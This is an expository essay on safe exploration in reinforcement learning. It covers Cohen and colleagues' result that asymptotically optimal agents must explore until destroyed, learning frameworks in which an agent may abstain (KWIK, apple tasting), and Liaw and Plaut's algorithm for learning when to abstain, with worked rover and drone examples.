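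In 2000, Hutter responded to his own example by proposing a weaker standard for scoring the agent. At each step, he compares the agent's choice with what the best policy would do from the same position, and an agent does well if the proportion of wrong decisions goes to zero. Choosing hell then counts as one wrong decision rather than the loss of T rewards. He calls this "fairer" because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. This is a reasonable way to judge the agent's ability, but a robot's owner can still lose the robot even if the agent meets the standard.

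Regret measured against an ordinary policy, such as a mentor's, does count the loss from ending up in Hell. However, this standard is only as demanding as the policy. An agent compared with a coin toss has zero expected regret if it also tosses a coin, even though it ends up in Hell half the time.

Measuring regret as a proportion doesn't help either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers an agent that is uncertain about its true reward function, and measures the share of the attainable value that the agent loses. If the agent has no way to learn about the true reward function, no policy can guarantee losing less than half of that value. This happens in particular when the agent has to make an irreversible decision early on, as in Heaven or Hell.

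### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

The Heaven or Hell example shows that no agent can guarantee low regret in every environment, but it does not rule out Hutter's weaker standard. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent guaranteed to meet a standard of this kind in every environment is still in danger, because it has to explore forever.

Their theorem covers all computable environments, meaning those in which a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward. This class is far larger than finite MDPs and includes environments with hidden states, no resets, and rules that change over time. The agent's value at any point is its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that 1 means the largest possible reward at every future step. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the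 best achievable value from its current position goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero on average over time.

Asymptotically optimal agents exist, at least in theory. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed the first strongly asymptotically optimal agent that looks only a bounded distance ahead. It explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. An earlier, weakly asymptotically optimal agent uses Thompson sampling. It picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again.

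The theorem also assumes that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Without it, an agent that would keep receiving nearly the largest possible reward forever could stop exploring, because nothing could be much better. The assumption still allows the largest reward to occur infinitely often, as long as it doesn't make up nearly all of the future that the agent cares about. A rover whose reward never exceeds 0.9 satisfies the assumption.

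Suppose this rover has crossed a narrow ledge seven times and gained nothing. Another possible environment is exactly like the real one, except that every reward is 1 after the eighth crossing. It is strange, but it is computable and agrees with everything the rover has seen.

If the rover never crosses again, it behaves identically in both environments, because it receives identical data. In the imagined one, its value stays at 0.9 or below, while each visit to the ledge offers a value of 1. The gap never closes, so the rover isn't asymptotically optimal there. But it must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so it has to make the eighth crossing. The same argument applies to every later crossing, which means the rover has to cross infinitely often.

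The argument applies to more than ledges. Cohen and colleagues prove in their "Try Everything" lemma that if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent will carry out every computable plan from it infinitely often, for any finite number of steps.

The rest of the proof is short. Take any event, and suppose that opportunities to cause it keep recurring. More precisely, there is a recognisable situation that occurs infinitely often, and a plan of some fixed length which, from that situation, causes the event with a probability of at least ε. The agent carries out this plan again and again. The probability that the event has not happened after n attempts is at most

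(1 − ε)ⁿ

which goes to zero. If each crossing of the ledge has a 1% chance of a fall, the rover is certain to fall eventually, because it never stops crossing.

With probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some time there are no more recognisable opportunities to cause it with even a small fixed probability. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, for which the event either happens or does not remain accessible at a positive fraction of steps.

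### What "destroyed or incapacitated" means

The theorem's name comes from applying it to the event "the agent gets destroyed". If this event becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The theorem holds for any of these definitions because it holds for every event.

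Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent acting in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would have to lose much of its normal capacity before it became unable to harm itself. They give the example of staff at psychiatric hospitals, who know that a patient can use even a pen for self-harm. They accept that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself.

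This is persuasive for an agent whose surroundings stay the same, but an agent can also become unable to destroy itself because somebody has made its surroundings safer. If falling were the rover's only danger and engineers put a barrier along every ledge, the rover would count as incapacitated even though it could still do all its work. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that destruction, if defined narrowly, could become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with real incapacity.

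The event doesn't have to involve damage to the agent. "The robot kills a bystander" also either happens or becomes inaccessible, and so does "the rover finds water". Thorough exploration is attractive because an agent that tries everything eventually finds whatever is still within its reach, but if the rover falls off the ledge before it finds water, it can no longer get there.

### Objections to the theorem

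One objection is that the theorem reveals little about good agents because its definition of optimality is so lenient. An agent in a trap counts as optimal, as it does under Hutter's scoring. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) had already noted that an agent can become weakly optimal by walking into traps where the best policy is simple. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same point to explain how exploration can incapacitate an agent and make it optimal, because every policy is optimal once the agent can't affect the world.

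Cohen and colleagues reply that this makes their result stronger. Asymptotic optimality only requires an agent to do as well as it can from wherever it ends up. This is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret, yet an agent that meets it is still doomed. The reply works if the theorem is an argument against using asymptotic optimality as a standard. Heaven or Hell shows that low regret is unattainable in general, and the theorem shows that asymptotic optimality, its natural replacement, is attainable but dangerous. Neither result implies that an agent with some other aim will be destroyed.

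Another objection is that the theorem puts no limit on how long the rover can take to fall, so the certainty of an eventual fall may have no practical importance. The proof requires infinitely many crossings of the ledge but no minimum frequency. If the rover crossed only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would make nine crossings in its first billion steps and have about a 91% chance of surviving them all.

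Cohen and colleagues' experiment suggests that existing agents don't explore this slowly. They tested Thompson sampling and two other asymptotically optimal agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step once an agent entered it. All three agents explored until they fell into traps, and all earned less than Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor. The three agents' initial beliefs made a trap as likely as an empty square, so they weren't assuming that the grid was safe. But the traps were very common, so the experiment can't show how long such agents would last where dangers are rare.

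The most important objection is that a real agent doesn't have to take every computable environment seriously. A commenter on *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Cohen's post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, wrote that he knows the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so he can do well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that the commenter is only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force us to choose between destroying ourselves and giving up both knowledge and policies that might be good.

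In the rover's case, the objection is partly correct. If the rover can rule out every environment in which the eighth crossing suddenly brings endless reward, the proof no longer applies and it can stop crossing. But ruling out an environment in advance is a form of prior knowledge, so the objection contradicts the premise that nothing distinguishes the actions beforehand. If the rover is wrong to rule out these environments, it could also miss the endless reward. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out all the time.

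### Agents that stop exploring

A Bayesian agent can make this kind of decision systematically. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, and explores only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. The best-known theoretical example is AIXI, whose prior covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring altogether.

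Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The familiar one always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent believes there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unfamiliar action once at the first step has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore.

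Suppose the agent tries the other action at step 100 and receives nothing. The probability that this action will never give reward is now 102/103, and one more trial has a value of at most 0.455. The agent therefore goes back to the familiar action for good. If the other action starts to give reward at step 150, the agent never finds out, and it loses half of the available reward from then on. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually discover the change, but only because it never stops trying the other action.

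In the LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai asked why the paper didn't simply conclude that we should use Bayesian agents. Cohen replied that a Bayesian agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but isn't guaranteed to strike the right balance, because the balance depends on its prior. Almost any policy is optimal under some prior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) likewise notes that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or is steered into them. A prior can also be too pessimistic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes "dogmatic beliefs" about catastrophic outcomes, which an agent may never explore enough to correct.

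### Is safe exploration possible without a mentor?

In the LessWrong post, Cohen writes that "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or another trusted entity explore on the agent's behalf. The paper argues more cautiously that researchers need to work out what they want from safe exploration, since the familiar standards are unsuitable. It compares the problem to bringing up a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that her mistakes are recoverable, so she might break an arm but not her neck. By the time she is independent, she should know enough to recognise which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

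Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, agreed in the same discussion that guaranteeing no violations at all would require a mentor who already meets that guarantee. But he thought a meaningful kind of safe exploration was still possible. When he tries a new food, he is uncertain whether he will like it but confident that it won't kill him. An agent with a good enough model of the world could similarly look for situations where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that nothing permanent will go wrong.

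Shah's proposal seems right, and it is compatible with the theorem because his agent would refuse some actions forever and so would not be asymptotically optimal in every environment. It is harder to say where the agent would get its confidence that an action is safe. Shah knows that restaurant food is safe because he has eaten similar food before and other people have eaten it too, so he relies on both regularity and outside information. An agent with neither would have no way to tell whether its first meal was safe, just as it cannot tell which action is safe in Heaven or Hell.

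It is also unclear what such an agent could guarantee. When another commenter asked for a standard weaker than asymptotic optimality but still useful in proofs, Cohen said he didn't think there was a really good answer, and offered only his own result about matching a mentor. Liaw and Plaut have since proved a regret bound without a mentor, but for a contextual bandit, not for general environments. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a cautious agent could also learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, just as someone who survives serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards.

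## What abstaining is, and what an agent can learn from it

An agent that refuses a risky action must do something else. Researchers usually call the alternative abstaining, but they use the word for three different acts: declining to act, asking for the answer, and handing over control.

In Liaw and Plaut's contextual bandit, abstaining means declining to act. The agent gets a reward of 0 and doesn't learn what reward it would have received from acting. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies something closer to asking for help. Its example is a smart speaker that can send a difficult request to a larger model on a server, which takes time and battery power but returns a reliable answer. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of handing over control, in which a self-driving car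 returns the wheel to its driver.

| Act | What it costs | What the agent sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to act | The reward it might have earned | Its next input, but not the result of the action it avoided |
| Asking for the answer | Delay, and the effort of whoever answers | The right answer for this input |
| Handing over control | The time and attention of whoever takes over | What the other party does, if the agent can watch |

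Cortes and colleagues also mention a doctor who orders more tests instead of making a diagnosis, but this example doesn't match their model. Tests usually reveal what is wrong with the patient, so the doctor is asking, while the learner in their model never sees the right answer after it abstains. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, write that an abstention could trigger either a conservative default policy or a review by a person, but an agent without a mentor has only the default policy.

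### The "knows what it knows" framework

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the best-known theory of abstention, the KWIK framework. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, H, one of which is correct. At each step it receives an input, which an adversary may have picked, and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is more than ε from the correct output, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner may abstain only a limited number of times, however long the run lasts. After each abstention it sees the correct output, or a noisy version of it.

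If the outputs have no noise and H is finite, the learner can keep every rule in H that fits the outputs seen so far. When the remaining rules all give the same output, it predicts that output. Otherwise it abstains, sees the correct output and removes the rules that gave a different one. Each abstention removes at least one rule and never the correct one, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

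Suppose a rover has to classify eight slopes, numbered from 1 (gentlest) to 8 (steepest). It knows only that if a slope is safe, so are all gentler ones. That leaves nine possible threshold rules. Rule 0 labels every slope unsafe, rule 1 labels only slope 1 safe, and so on up to rule 8, which labels them all safe. Suppose rule 8 is correct and the slopes arrive in order. At slope 1, rule 0's label differs from that of the other eight rules, so the rover abstains, sees that the slope is safe and eliminates rule 0. At slope 2, only rule 1's label differs from the rest, so the rover abstains again and eliminates rule 1. Continuing this way, it abstains eight times and never makes a mistake.

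A learner that may make mistakes can go with the majority of the remaining rules. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so nine rules become at most four, then two, then one, and the learner makes at most 3 mistakes. The largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force every deterministic learner to make is called the Littlestone dimension. It is 3 for these nine rules, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) extends the dimension to learners that can also abstain.

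Only some of those mistakes are harmful. If the first slope is number 5, five of the nine rules classify it as unsafe, and at worst the rover avoids a slope it could have climbed. If the first slope is number 4, five rules classify it as safe, and a mistake could tip the rover onto its side.

For other sets of rules, the gap between the two kinds of learner is very large. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) gives an example in which the inputs are strings of n binary digits and exactly one string is positive. A learner that always predicts "negative" makes one mistake and then knows the answer. A learner that must never be wrong may need to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is over a million for n = 20. But if the positive input is the one that destroys the robot, the first learner's mistake will destroy it.

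*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies the cases in between. If k mistakes are allowed, its algorithm abstains at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) times. For a million rules, that is 2,000 abstentions with one mistake allowed and 300 with two, compared with 999,999 for elimination. An agent that cannot survive even one mistake does not benefit from this reduction.

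The guarantee of no mistakes also depends on one of the rules being correct. Suppose slope 2 is unsafe because it is covered in ice. A rover that has already seen that slope 5 is safe has eliminated every rule that would make it abstain on slope 2, so it wrongly predicts that slope 2 is safe. Zhang and Chaudhuri allow the truth to differ from the best rule on up to l inputs. They show that for some finite sets of rules, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times can be forced to make at least l mistakes.

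### KWIK contains a teacher

KWIK can limit the number of abstentions only because an answer follows each one. Balsubramani describes abstention in this framework as "a couched label request". Without answers, the rover cannot cross out any rules. With nine rules left, it abstains every time it meets slope 1, even if that happens ten thousand times and every slope is safe.

Li and colleagues designed KWIK for reinforcement learning, where the answer can come from the agent's own experience. In their navigation example, an agent travels repeatedly across a network of paths and sees the cost of each edge it crosses. After one trip at a cost of 13, it can work out some of the other costs, but not that of one edge on another path. They write that "a safe thing to assume provisionally is that it's zero", which encourages the agent to try that path. Its total cost turns out to be 12. This optimism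 under uncertainty is sensible when the worst outcome is a high-cost trip, but it is the policy the agent most needs to avoid if the unknown edge could lead off a cliff.

So the answer in KWIK comes either from a teacher or from trying the unknown action. Occasionally it can come from another source. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that can guess which branch a program will take and start on it early. If the processor waits instead, it still sees which guess would have been right, because the program reaches the branch anyway.

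Yang, Jin and Tan (2024) give an example of abstaining in *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention*. A company abstains by paying an advertising platform a fixed price per sale instead of per click. It avoids the risk of paying for clicks that don't lead to sales, but still sees how well the platform's advertisements work. Yang and colleagues remark that if the company saw nothing after abstaining, it would just be skipping a turn. A rover usually can't abstain and still see the outcome, because nobody sees whether a slope would have tipped it over unless something drives onto the slope.

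### Learning from mistakes instead

An agent can still learn if it gets no answers after abstaining, provided it sometimes acts and can survive the result. In the classic model, "apple tasting", a learner must taste or discard each apple, and it finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. Discarding a good apple and tasting a rotten one both count as mistakes. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of spam filters, whose users rarely check the messages marked as spam, and predictions of reoffending, which nobody can check if the person stays in prison.

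Suppose there are endless kinds of apple and only one is good. A learner that discards everything never finds it. If the learner instead tastes one unfamiliar apple in a hundred, chosen at random, it bites into at most about 100 rotten apples over 10,000 rounds and discards the good kind about 100 times before first tasting it. That is about 200 mistakes, or 2√T, where T is the number of rounds. If only one kind is rotten, the learner can taste everything and make only one mistake. Raman and colleagues prove that when one of the rules is correct, the expected number of mistakes stays constant, grows as √T or grows as T, depending on the set of rules. The √T case arises because the learner doesn't see the answer when it discards an apple, and it disappears if the learner always sees the answer.

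*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) shows that it helps a learner to choose the order in which it faces the inputs. When one of the rules is correct, the number of mistakes over n points can grow at four possible rates, including one that is at most logarithmic. The rover, for instance, could start on the gentlest slope and work upwards, making at most one mistake, though that mistake would be driving onto the first slope that is too steep.

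Several other models differ mainly in when the learner sees the answer. In *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020), the learner always sees it. In the model from Cortes and colleagues, the learner sees it only after predicting, and in the one from Gangrade and colleagues, only after abstaining. In the table, N is the number of rules the learner can follow, and c is the loss for abstaining when the loss for a wrong prediction is 1.

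| Model | Answer after abstaining? | Answer after predicting? | Guarantee over T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neu and Zhivotovskiy | Yes | Yes | Regret of at most ln N / (2(1 − 2c)), for c below 1/2 |
| Cortes and colleagues | No | Yes | Regret of at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln N) |
| Gangrade and colleagues | Yes | No | About T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) extra abstentions, for a chosen μ between 0 and 1 |

With 100 rules and c = 0.4, Neu and Zhivotovskiy's bound is 11.5 for a run of any length. Cortes and colleagues' bound is 327 after 10,000 steps and 3,269 after a million. The missing answers may not explain the whole difference, because Cortes and colleagues also compare the learner with rules that can abstain, which is a harder standard. Neu and Zhivotovskiy say it is unclear whether a bound like theirs is possible in that model.

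Gangrade and colleagues' learner sees answers only when it asks, so when the remaining rules disagree, it asks with probability p and otherwise guesses. A bad rule then causes roughly 1/p mistakes before the learner catches it. With p = 1/100, it asks about 100 times in 10,000 steps, but each bad rule may cause about 100 mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off as the number of steps T grows. KWIK avoids the trade-off by assuming that some rule is right everywhere, whereas here even the best rule may have to keep abstaining.

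### Strange inputs among ordinary ones

Recent theory comes closer to describing a deployed agent, which mostly gets ordinary inputs and occasionally a very strange one. In Yu and Blanchard's model, ordinary inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary can insert any number of others. Abstaining counts as an error only when the input is ordinary, and the learner never finds out which inputs were inserted.

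Yu and Blanchard prove that if the learner doesn't know the distribution, then for any α from 0 to 1 it can be forced to make, on average, at least T^α/32 mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 wrong abstentions over T steps. This is true even for some sets of rules that are as simple as thresholds by the usual measure (a VC dimension of 1), and even if the learner sees every answer. With α = 0, this means that a learner whose expected number of mistakes is below 1/32 can be forced to abstain wrongly on at least half of all steps, on average.

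Blanchard and colleagues found an algorithm that matches this trade-off up to constant factors. It can keep both kinds of error to around √T, or 100 in 10,000 steps if constants are ignored, compared with around T^(3/4), or 1,000, for Yu and Blanchard's earlier algorithm. Knowing the distribution helps far more. When it is known and the set of rules has a VC dimension of 1, their bound over 10,000 steps is 32 mistakes and an average of at most two wrong abstentions.

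When the distribution is unknown, a learner that never sees the correct answer after abstaining has almost the same guarantee as one that does. Blanchard and colleagues' learner achieves this by updating its rules only when it makes a mistake. Learning from errors instead of from a teacher is fine for a spam filter, but the theory counts every error as 1, however much harm the error does.

An abstaining agent can still learn from the inputs it sees. The algorithm in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) starts by abstaining for a block of steps, for example 100 out of 10,000, to see what inputs occur. It then builds pairs of rules that enclose the possible answers. For the rover, one rule in a pair might classify slopes up to 3 as safe, and the other slopes up to 5. The pair gives an answer wherever its rules agree and abstains on slopes 4 and 5. If the true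 limit is between 3 and 5, the pair is never wrong. But the learner doesn't know which pair encloses the true limit, and it finds out by making predictions and seeing some of them fail.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

All of these models assume that abstaining does no serious harm. Liaw and Plaut's assumption is especially strong, since abstaining gives a reward of exactly 0 on every input. This is hard to defend in the settings of their two examples of irreparable error, a fatal car crash and a fatal mistake by a surgical robot.

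A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second has no reliably safe way to abstain. If it stops steering, it leaves its lane. If it brakes to a halt, the car behind may hit it. If it hands control to a driver who needs ten seconds to put down a book and look at the road, it travels 300 metres in the meantime. A surgeon can safely decline to operate on a stable patient before the first incision, but can't safely stop after clamping an artery, because every minute of inaction may damage tissue.

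Treating a dangerous default as harmless can make a cautious agent reckless. Suppose the car calculates that carrying on could at worst give a reward of −2, while stopping in its lane would actually give −10. If it assumes that stopping gives 0, it will stop, because it has been pessimistic only about carrying on. It could compare the worst case for both options, but then it needs to know how bad stopping can be, and it can't safely find out by trying.

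Another limitation of the bandit model is that abstaining has no effect on later inputs. But a car that has stopped in a tunnel is in a new situation with new dangers. In an MDP, abstaining is an action like any other and can lead into a trap.

A safe default must therefore be available from every state where the agent might need it, and it must work before the harm occurs. This restricts what the agent does beforehand. A novice helicopter pilot, for example, might stay close to the ground so that switching off remains safe. The default must also lead to a state where the agent can wait for as long as necessary. A rover that parks whenever it is uncertain may be safe for a day but run out of power if it has to wait a month.

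The default also shouldn't depend on whatever made the agent uncertain. If fog has blocked the view of the car's cameras, a plan to pull over is little use if the car needs those cameras to find the hard shoulder. And the default's risk has to be low enough for repeated use, because small risks add up.

For the car, a default that meets these conditions would have to slow down, signal, find a gap and steer to a place where the car can stay. That is a complete driving policy, and someone must test it before the car relies on it.

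## An algorithm that learns when to abstain

An agent with a safe default still has to learn when to use it. Liaw and Plaut (AISTATS 2026) give an algorithm for this and prove that its regret is sublinear, without a mentor or any limit on how bad a mistake can be.

### The model

The setting is the contextual bandit described earlier, in which the agent either abstains for a reward of 0 or follows a policy it learned in training, which Liaw and Plaut call committing. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and the reward for committing, r(x), is at most 1 but has no lower limit. They justify this asymmetry by noting that a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit.

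Suppose, for example, that a delivery drone has learned to fly in still air. Its only input is the crosswind, positive from the left and negative from the right, so n = 1. It can stay on the ground or fly the way it learned to. It only has to learn which winds to fly in, and never improves its flying.

The origin, x = 0, stands for the most familiar input, and the distance ‖x‖ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing at the origin gives a positive reward, because otherwise the best policy might be never to commit. They also assume that r is Lipschitz with a known constant L. Together, these assumptions give the agent a guarantee about inputs it has never tried:

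r(x) > −L‖x‖

With L = 1, a flight loses less than 3 in a crosswind of 3 but might lose almost 1,000 in a crosswind of 1,000.

The inputs are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The agent learns about r only when it commits, after which it sees r(x) plus noise whose spread is no wider than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

### Why one careless commit can cost too much

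Liaw and Plaut's first theorem concerns heavy-tailed inputs, whose average distance from the origin, E‖x‖, is infinite. They prove that for some reward function, any agent that always commits at the first step has infinite expected regret.

The proof uses r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, which falls as steeply as the Lipschitz constant allows. Abstaining would have given 0, so committing at the first step causes a regret of at least L‖x‖ − 1. The expected regret is therefore at least

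L·E‖x‖ − 1 = ∞

Later steps can't compensate, because the regret of a step is never negative.

The Cauchy distribution is a standard example. It looks like a bell curve in the middle, but the probability of an input further than R from the origin is about 0.64/R, so doubling the distance only halves the probability. Inputs between 10 and 20 add about 0.44 to the average distance, inputs between 20 and 40 add another 0.44, and each further doubling adds about the same amount, so the average distance is infinite.

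Waiting a fixed number of steps before the first commit doesn't help. Committing with a fixed probability doesn't help either, because 1% of an infinite loss is still infinite. Standard bandit algorithms have the same problem because they begin by trying every action, whatever the input. When L = 1, an agent that made its first commit only within a distance of 10 would risk a loss of less than 10.

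### When caution is not enough

The second theorem describes a case where no algorithm can do well. Suppose that every input in a run of T steps is at distance exactly T from the origin, and that there are two possible reward functions, both of which satisfy all the assumptions. Under r⁺, the policy works everywhere and committing always gives 1. Under r⁻, committing gives 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT on every input the agent meets.

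Let p be the probability that the agent ever commits. Until its first commit it has seen nothing that depends on the reward function, so p is the same for both. If r⁻ is true (and T > 1/L), a single commit costs at least LT − 1. If r⁺ is true, never committing costs T. Giving each function a probability of 1/2, the expected regret is at least

p·(LT − 1)/2 + (1 − p)·T/2

The two weights, p and 1 − p, sum to one, so this is a weighted average of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2 and can't be below the smaller of them. Both grow linearly with T. The regret under at least one of the two functions must be as large as the average, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. (The last line of Liaw and Plaut's own proof multiplies by the smaller of p and 1 − p, which can be zero. The weighted average avoids this problem.)

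With L = 1 and T = 10,000, committing once might lead to a regret of 9,999, and never committing might lead to a regret of 10,000. Whatever the agent does, its expected regret is at least 4,999.5 under one of the two functions. This is much like the Heaven or Hell problem, except that the agent can delay the choice for as long as it likes. Delaying doesn't help because the agent never receives any evidence.

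The inputs in this theorem move further away as T grows. If the distribution is fixed, the inputs stay where they are, so a mistake on any one of them eventually becomes small compared with T. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee covers the fixed-distribution case.

### How the algorithm works

The agent knows T, L and σ. Before the run it draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and divides the space into cubes, called bins, with sides of length

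w = T^(−1/(n+2))

The bins that touch the ball form the trusted region. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. If the input is outside the trusted region, it abstains.
2. If the input is in a trusted bin, it looks up k, the number of times it has committed in that bin, and μ̂, the average reward it observed there.
3. It abstains if μ̂ + γ(k) + L√n·w < 0. Otherwise it commits and updates k and μ̂.

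The quantity γ(k) allows for bad luck in the observations:

γ(k) = √((σ² + nL²w²)·ln(2T⁴)/(c·k))

where c is a constant from the inequality that limits how far an average can stray from its true value. The diagonal of a bin is √n·w, so L√n·w is the most that the reward can vary within one bin. When the inequality in step 3 holds, the agent has certified the bin as harmful. It never commits there again, so no new evidence can reverse the decision.

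The algorithm is pessimistic outside the trusted region and optimistic inside it. Outside, it abstains even if the policy might work perfectly there. Inside, γ(0) is infinite, so the agent commits on the first input in every bin and keeps committing in that bin until the evidence proves that doing so is harmful. Liaw and Plaut call the quantity the algorithm compares with zero a "pessimistic upper bound", but it is an optimistic estimate of the effect of committing, like the bound in the UCB algorithm.

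The agent can be optimistic in the trusted region because no commit there can lose more than L(ln T + √n·w), which is tiny compared with T, so no single mistake can ruin the run. Much of the region may still be harmful. The agent starts by committing everywhere in it and then rules out bins, whereas methods with a safe seed start from a small safe set and expand it.

### A worked case

Suppose the drone has 500,000 steps, L = 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The true reward function, which the drone isn't given, is 1 − |x|, so it should fly only when the crosswind is below 1 in either direction.

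The trusted radius is ln 500,000, or about 13.1, and each bin is 0.0126 wide, which makes about 2,080 bins. The reward at the edge of the region is about −12.1, which is the worst outcome the algorithm allows here. It will act in such winds at least once if they occur.

With c = 1/2, the standard value for this kind of noise, γ(k) is about 10.3/√k. In the bin at a crosswind of 6, the mean reward is −5. The drone needs five flights to certify this bin if the observed average is exactly −5, and 18 if the average is as far above −5 as the confidence interval allows.

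| Mean reward in the bin | Commits needed if the observed average is exact | Commits needed at most | Total loss, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 1 | 3 | 36 |
| −5 | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| −1 | 110 | 437 | 437 |
| −0.1 | 13,900 | 55,700 | 5,570 |

The maximum figures assume that every confidence interval is correct. Mildly harmful bins can cause a larger total loss than very harmful ones, because the agent needs many more observations to distinguish them from harmless ones. In practice, the drone never certifies the bin with a mean of −0.1. If the crosswinds follow a Cauchy distribution of scale 1, only about 900 of the 500,000 inputs fall in that bin, and flying in all of them loses about 90.

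About 4.8% of these Cauchy inputs, or 24,200 over the run, are outside the trusted region. Abstaining on them is correct here, so it causes no regret. If the policy had worked in every wind with a reward of 1, the drone would have lost a total reward of 24,200 by staying on the ground, and it would never have discovered the mistake. For Gaussian inputs with a variance of 5, only about four in a billion are outside the region.

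### The regret bound

Let ν̄(R) be the probability that an input is at least R from the origin. Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is

O((L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·ν̄(ln T))

where O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of" for large T. The first term covers commits inside the trusted region. The second covers abstentions outside it, each of which forgoes a reward of at most 1. For any fixed distribution, ν̄(ln T) goes to zero as T grows, so the total is sublinear. In the second impossibility theorem every input is outside the radius, ν̄(ln T) is 1, and the bound becomes linear, as it must.

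How fast the second term shrinks relative to T depends on the tails of the input distribution. The term vanishes for Gaussian inputs and is about 0.64T/ln T for Cauchy inputs, which is only just sublinear. In the Cauchy case, the average loss per step falls from 0.048 at 500,000 steps to 0.031 at a billion, and halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

A designer who knows the tails are heavy can choose a radius that grows faster than ln T. For Cauchy inputs in one dimension, a radius of T^(1/6) makes the whole bound grow as T^(5/6), ignoring logarithms. But the worst loss per commit then also grows as T^(1/6). And this choice helps only in very long runs, because T^(1/6) doesn't overtake ln T until T is about 24 million.

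The first term has a similar problem. Even in one dimension, with every constant set to 1 (including L + σ²), it stays below T only after about 24 million steps. In shorter runs, it allows an average regret of more than 1 per step, which is worse than always abstaining. The problem gets much worse with each added dimension.

| Dimensions, n | Growth of the first term, ignoring logarithms | Trusted bins when T = 500,000 | T at which the first term falls below T |
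|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(2/3) | 2,080 | 24 million |
| 2 | T^(3/4) | 380,000 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3 | T^(4/5) | 25 million | 10³⁹ |
| 10 | T^(11/12) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10³⁹⁰ |

In three dimensions there are 50 times as many bins as steps, so the agent can't visit most of them even once. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the bound is most meaningful in low dimensions. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so an agent that used camera images would first need to reduce each one to very few numbers.

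Setting the constants to 1 also understates the bound. With L = σ = 1 and c = 1/2, the explicit bound in the proof is about 560 million for the drone's 500,000 steps, although the drone can't lose more than about 13 per step, or 6.6 million in all. In one dimension, that bound falls below T only after more than 10¹⁷ steps. The theorem is therefore best read as a result about how regret grows in the long run, since it gives no useful limit for a run of realistic length.

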